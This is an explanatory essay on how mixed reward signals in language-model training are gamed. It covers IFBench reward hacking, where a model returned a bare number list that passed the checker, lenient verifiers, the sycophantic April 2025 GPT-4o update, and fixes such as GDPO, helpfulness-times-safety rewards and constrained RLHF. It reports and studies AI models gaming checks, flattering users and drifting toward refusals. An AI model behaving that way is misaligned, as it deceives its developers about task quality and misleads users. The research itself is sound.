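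Rewards based on checked outcomes are less vulnerable to flattery than user approval, but they are no harder to hack. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied IFBench, a benchmark that adds a checkable rule to an ordinary request. Given only the request, the AI model DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a full explanation. When it also had to include exactly five numbers, it returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and received full marks from the checker. Three other AI models, acting as judges, gave that answer an average of 2 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the answer without the rule. Among leading models, those that followed the rules best tended to give the worst answers to the requests.

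A checker that makes mistakes gives a model another way to earn reward without being correct. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested lenient checkers of the kind developers build in practice, in a setting where the exact reward was also available for every answer. In every repeat of the experiment, training with a lenient checker led to lower true reward than training on the exact reward. The size of the harm may depend on how many answers exploit the checker's mistakes at the start of training. In simulations for *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), correctness fell throughout training when the initial share of these answers was 50%. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 10% it kept rising along with the reward.

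### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-known failure of a mixed reward was an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem in early usage. That night it changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

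OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter account from earlier the same week, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The longer account says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

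Two changes to a reward mixture can cause a problem together even if each passes on its own. In an invented example, the main reward scores an honest answer 0.5 points above a flattering one on a certain kind of prompt, and each change adds 0.3 points to the flattering answer. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores higher, and training makes it more likely. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.1 points higher, and training favors it on every prompt of that kind, even though the main reward has not changed.

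OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and neither account gives the weights or the results of a training run without the thumbs signal, so the ratings are a plausible but unproven cause of the sycophancy. The longer account also defends the ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In a reaction quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe welcomed the disclosure but wrote that "including thumbs up data at all is risky", because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

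The update passed through four kinds of checks before release.

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Test sets for maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | None measured sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Nothing that blocked the release | They mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by expert staff | Some felt the model was slightly off | OpenAI put more trust in the numbers |
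| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like it | It measured ratings, preferences and usage |

The user trial was not much of an independent check on the new reward, because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same reactions that the update had trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to please people in the moment would do well on that test. Only the expert testers had a different source of information, and OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before release, let qualitative concerns block a launch, and give long-term satisfaction more weight.

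Meta's team gave user reactions a more limited role. According to Nie's paper, the team tried to predict five signals, including whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes and whether they would react with a heart or a thumbs-up. Because this data stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, the team used a model of trained annotators' preferences as the main reward. It used only two of the signals, continuing and thumbs-up, and only to choose which answers to include as training examples. Nie and colleagues describe the use of user signals in reinforcement learning as an open question.

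Even with that arrangement, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9% when Meta released version 12 to a sample of them. Before release, the team had measured how often its reward models preferred the new version's answers to the old one's. Successful versions usually won between 50% and 65% of the time on prompts from real users. Version 12 won 70.7% on those prompts but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. The team concluded that training had led the model to give answers that the reward model couldn't score reliably. It now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two sets of prompts, as a warning. The next three versions did better.

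That limit is a rule of thumb, since it rests mostly on one clear failure. The comparison behind it is still a good idea, because an implausibly high score can be evidence against a model. English inspectors reasoned similarly about ambulances that arrived in just under eight minutes suspiciously often. But Meta's final test was a week of user engagement, which can show that a model has stopped appealing to people but not that it appeals to them for bad reasons.

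### What a weight does in a sum

The simplest way to mix rewards is to add them up:

total reward = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

This is the same kind of weighted average that CMS uses, so nominal and effective weights can differ here too. Suppose a developer gives equal weights to an approval reward with a standard deviation of 2 across answers and an outcome reward with a standard deviation of 0.5. An answer one standard deviation above average on approval gains 2 points, while one that is equally far above average on outcomes gains 0.5, so approval has four times the effective weight. If the two rewards are uncorrelated, approval accounts for 4/(4 + 0.25), or 94%, of the variance in the total. To make them count equally, the developer would have to weight the outcome reward four times as heavily as the approval reward. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into computer programs, warns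 that a component with a high variance can dominate the sum whatever the designer intended.

Adding rewards together also loses information. Suppose an answer earns one point for being correct and another for having the right format. A correct but badly formatted answer scores (1, 0), and a wrong but well-formatted one scores (0, 1). Both total 1, so training reinforces them equally and good formatting fully compensates for a wrong answer.

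The Nvidia paper *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related loss of information in GRPO. Suppose the model writes two answers to a prompt. If one scores 0 in total and the other 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer instead scores 2 because it satisfied both rewards, the advantages are the same, since dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. GDPO standardises each reward within the group before adding them. The advantages in the second case then become −1.41 and 1.41, so training more strongly reinforces the answer that satisfied both rewards.

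Standardising first also separates (1, 0) from (0, 1), but only in some groups. The table gives a worked example with four answers, of which one is correct, two have the right format and one is neither correct nor in the right format.

| Answer (correct, format) | Total | Advantage if summed first | Advantage if standardised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
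| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

The correct answer now gets more credit because correctness was rarer in this group. If the group had contained only the first two answers, the two standardised rewards would have cancelled out, and both answers would have had an advantage of zero under either method. The same happens in an example that Liu and colleagues use to support GDPO, with three answers that score (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). So GDPO keeps some distinctions that a plain sum loses, but only the weights determine which of two failures counts as worse.

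The gains in their experiments are modest and fairly consistent. They trained a small model to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and 80.7% of answers were in the right format with GDPO, compared with 76.3% with GRPO. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, an apparently simpler fix, produced no correctly formatted answers. Other papers have adopted the method, including *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), which is about models that search for information.

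In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained models on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Staying short is much easier than being right, and one model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 training steps while its correctness dropped. They then cut the weight of the length reward to see whether the model would focus more on correctness. Cutting it to 75% or 50% of its original value hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit, and they saw a clear effect only at 25%.

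Giving the model the length reward only when its answer was also correct worked better. The table shows results for a model with seven billion parameters on AIME, a difficult maths competition.

| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Rewards summed | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Rewards standardised separately | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Summed, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
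| Standardised separately, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a gap of three or four points is weak evidence. But the last method was also more accurate than the one above it on the other four maths tests, by between 0.2 and 3 points. Without the condition, both methods left this model worse at AIME than it was before training. It had learned to give shorter answers, which was easy, and this made it less accurate.

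### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI used a different rule for GPT-5, which came out a few months after the sycophantic update. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how earlier models learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. The newer training scores the answer instead. One reward model rates its helpfulness, *h*, and another rates its safety, *s*, both from 0 to 1, and

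reward = *h* × *s*.

The invented scores below are for a request that could serve a fireworks display or a bomb.

| Answer | *h* | *s* | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Safety standards and a checklist for a licensed supplier | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

If the reward is the average of helpfulness and safety, fully helpful but dangerous instructions score the same as a refusal, whereas if it is the product, they score zero. With the product, raising helpfulness by 0.1 raises the reward by 0.1 × *s*, where *s* is the safety score, so the gain is the full 0.1 when the answer is safe and zero when it is clearly unsafe. Ranking answers by this product gives the same order as ranking them by the geometric mean of the two scores.

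The definition of helpfulness can also discourage flattery. An answer can score well by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's underlying well-being with a clear explanation and useful alternatives. Raters who follow this definition should mark down an answer that flatters someone into a bad decision, a safeguard that a thumbs-up button lacks.

OpenAI compared the new training with the older refusal training on otherwise matched models. In a blind side-by-side comparison, people rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% of the old model's. They found the new model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the old model's 30%, with the rest ties. The new model's unsafe answers also tended to be less dangerous. On requests related to biological weapons, where OpenAI compared its released models, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm,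 against 42.7% for the earlier model o3. Automatic grading showed a small loss of safety on openly malicious requests.

These results support the new training method as a whole, but they don't show how much multiplying the two scores contributed. The new models were also trained on different examples, which taught them to offer partial help, and OpenAI had rewritten the policy on what counts as unsafe. Comparing *h* × *s* with a weighted sum of the same two scores would show the effect of multiplying, but Yuan and colleagues do not report that comparison.

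Multiplying the scores also gives training no way to rank the answers in a group if they all score 0 for safety, because they all earn 0. Similarly, a hospital with a very high death rate may lose nothing for one more death. OpenAI's safety score has intermediate values for minor violations, which should make such ties rarer.

### Thresholds and weights that adjust themselves

A third approach sets a target for each reward and lets the rewards' weights change. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) observed that a reward stops being a good guide beyond some level, which they call its proxy point. They found each proxy point by training a model on that reward alone and noting where a separate evaluation score stopped rising and began to fall. When they considered two rewards together, the best levels were different because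 the rewards were correlated.

The training problem is then to maximise a main reward *r*₀ while keeping every other reward at or above its threshold θ. The usual way to solve it is to maximise

*r*₀ + *μ*₁(*r*₁ − θ₁) + *μ*₂(*r*₂ − θ₂),

where the weights *μ* change during training. While *r*₁ is below its threshold, *μ*₁ rises and the model gets more reward for improving it. Once *r*₁ passes the threshold, *μ*₁ falls towards zero. In the version that did best, each reward had to land on its target, and the weight could become negative, so that the model lost reward for overshooting. The main reward in that version was for staying close to the original model.

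The experiment was small even for its time and used GPT-2, a model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured the reply's overlap with a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same purpose, such as asking a question. The evaluation score was an average of other automatic measures, with no human raters. In this setting, the adjustable weights beat fixed weights tuned to a similar extent, and they held up better when training ran three times as long. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower made the results worse, so the method depends on knowing the right targets, which requires some access to the true objective.

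Recent work has kept the idea and improved the mathematics. Moskovitz's team noted that methods like theirs guarantee good behaviour only for the average of the successive models, not for the last one, which a developer would release. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this problem, using thresholds that set minimum performance on the secondary objectives.

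CMS's safety cap also uses a threshold, but it limits the total for hospitals that fall short without changing the weights. The benchmarks in the payment score loosely resemble Moskovitz's ceiling, but a hospital loses nothing by exceeding a benchmark, and CMS did not set the benchmarks by finding the level at which a survey score stops tracking good care.

### Approval as the counterweight

At OpenAI the approval signal was the one that needed restraining. Approval can also restrain a checker. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, who created IFBench, trained a model on checkable rules and found that it sometimes forgot the request. In one case it answered a maths problem about a flower shop by repeating the required keywords in bold. They then added a score from a general preference model. If *V* is the reward from the checker and *S*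 the preference score, the final reward is

- *V* + 1 if *V* is above zero and *S* is above 7
- *V* − 0.5 if *V* is above zero and *S* is 7 or less
- *V* if the answer followed none of the rules.

The threshold for the preference score was seven, which was about the average. An answer can earn points for its preference score only if it also obeys at least one rule. For those answers, scoring above the threshold rather than below it is worth 1.5 points, which is a lot if each rule is worth one.

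Yoon's team tried to discourage answers that ignore the request, without using an approval model. They measured how likely the original model would have been to write the answer if it had seen only the request and not the rule. An answer that ignores the request is very unlikely by that measure. Adding this likelihood directly to the reward failed because repeated phrases are highly predictable, and the model's answers filled up with them. The team instead gave a fixed bonus of 0.1 to any answer that follows at least one rule and whose likelihood lies between those of two reference answers from the original model, one written with the rule and one without. An answer whose likelihood is above the upper reference gets no reward at all.

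The table gives both teams' results. IFBench measures how often the model follows the rules. Pyatkin's team measured quality with AlpacaEval, a benchmark of ordinary chat answers, and Yoon's team used an AI judge's ratings from 1 to 10, so the quality figures are comparable only within a study.

| Training | Rules followed (IFBench) | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| *Pyatkin and colleagues, one model* | | |
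| Before | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checker only | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checker and preference score | 30 | 31.6 |
| *Yoon and colleagues, average of five model settings* | | |
| Before | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Checker only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| Checker and limited likelihood bonus | 34.64 | 4.59 |

The preference score restored most of the lost quality but kept only about a quarter of the gain in following rules. The likelihood bonus restored all of the lost quality and kept about 43% of the gain. Some of the gain that was lost presumably had no value, since it came from answers like the one about the flower shop. On three other benchmarks with broader criteria, the models trained with the likelihood bonus beat their starting points in 40 of 45 comparisons, against 14 of 45 for checker-only training. This is better evidence than the quality scores, because the researchers had not designed the reward around those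 benchmarks.

Pyatkin and colleagues stopped the mixed run after 1,100 steps, and a different length or a different cutoff for *S* might have given a better balance. They tested one combination and recommended more work on others. Yoon and colleagues varied much more but relied on AI judges for quality, and those judges' ratings can be biased.

### Which hospital lessons carry over

Adding scores together lets a high score on one measure offset a low score on another, whether the scores belong to hospitals or AI models. GAO's audit found that Hospital B got its bonus because of its low spending. In the same way, user approval can make up for what the main reward deducts from a flattering answer.

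The same goes for effective weights. GDPO serves the purpose in training that standardising each group of measures serves in the hospital star ratings. Difficulty also matters in both settings. Liu's models improved first on length, the easier reward, much as the invented hospital with 100 staff hours favoured the survey. Liu's experiment is more informative than any hospital evidence in one respect, because the researchers could change one weight, hold everything else fixed and see the effect.

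Harms can also go unmeasured in both hospital scoring and AI training. The hospital payment score could not detect an overdose months after discharge, and OpenAI's release checks could not detect sycophancy. Adding more measures did not help in either case because the new ones did not cover these harms. OpenAI had the advantage of faster feedback. Its testers noticed something before the release, and users made the problem obvious within days, whereas ward nurses do not see what patients do with their pills months after discharge.

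Hospital payment and AI training differ mostly in how strongly and how quickly a score affects behavior. Medicare's bonuses and penalties were small enough for a hospital manager to ignore. In AI training, the reward determines nearly every adjustment to the model, though many developers also add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In Yoon's experiments, the coefficient on that penalty was 0.001.

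Hospitals receive the money about two years after the care, when the ward may have a new manager, and this delay further weakens the incentive. Liu's model got its reward after every batch of answers and had learned to keep them short within 100 steps.

Professional norms are the hardest difference to measure and possibly the largest. Most nurses would keep checking for infections even if the infection rate were dropped from the formula. A language model's habits from earlier training play a similar role, but reinforcement learning changes those habits, while a bonus leaves a nurse's conscience mostly unchanged. Somebody at an ambulance service had to alter the recorded times, but a model can learn a trick without anyone deciding to cheat, as long as the trick turns up in a few answers and earns more reward than the alternatives.

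For these reasons, the Medicare findings are poor evidence that approval rewards are safe in AI training, even though paying for survey scores there produced little sign of successful coaching. The English star ratings are a better comparison because they put chief executives' jobs at risk and led some ambulance services to alter their recorded times. Even that incentive was weak and slow compared with the one in AI training.

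Doctors alleged that the hospital at Roseburg gamed its scores by refusing patients. This is harder for a chatbot to do in training, because the developer chooses the prompts and a refused prompt still gets a score. A reward for safety alone would still encourage refusals, but under OpenAI's product rule a bare refusal gets a reward close to zero because it counts as safe but unhelpful.
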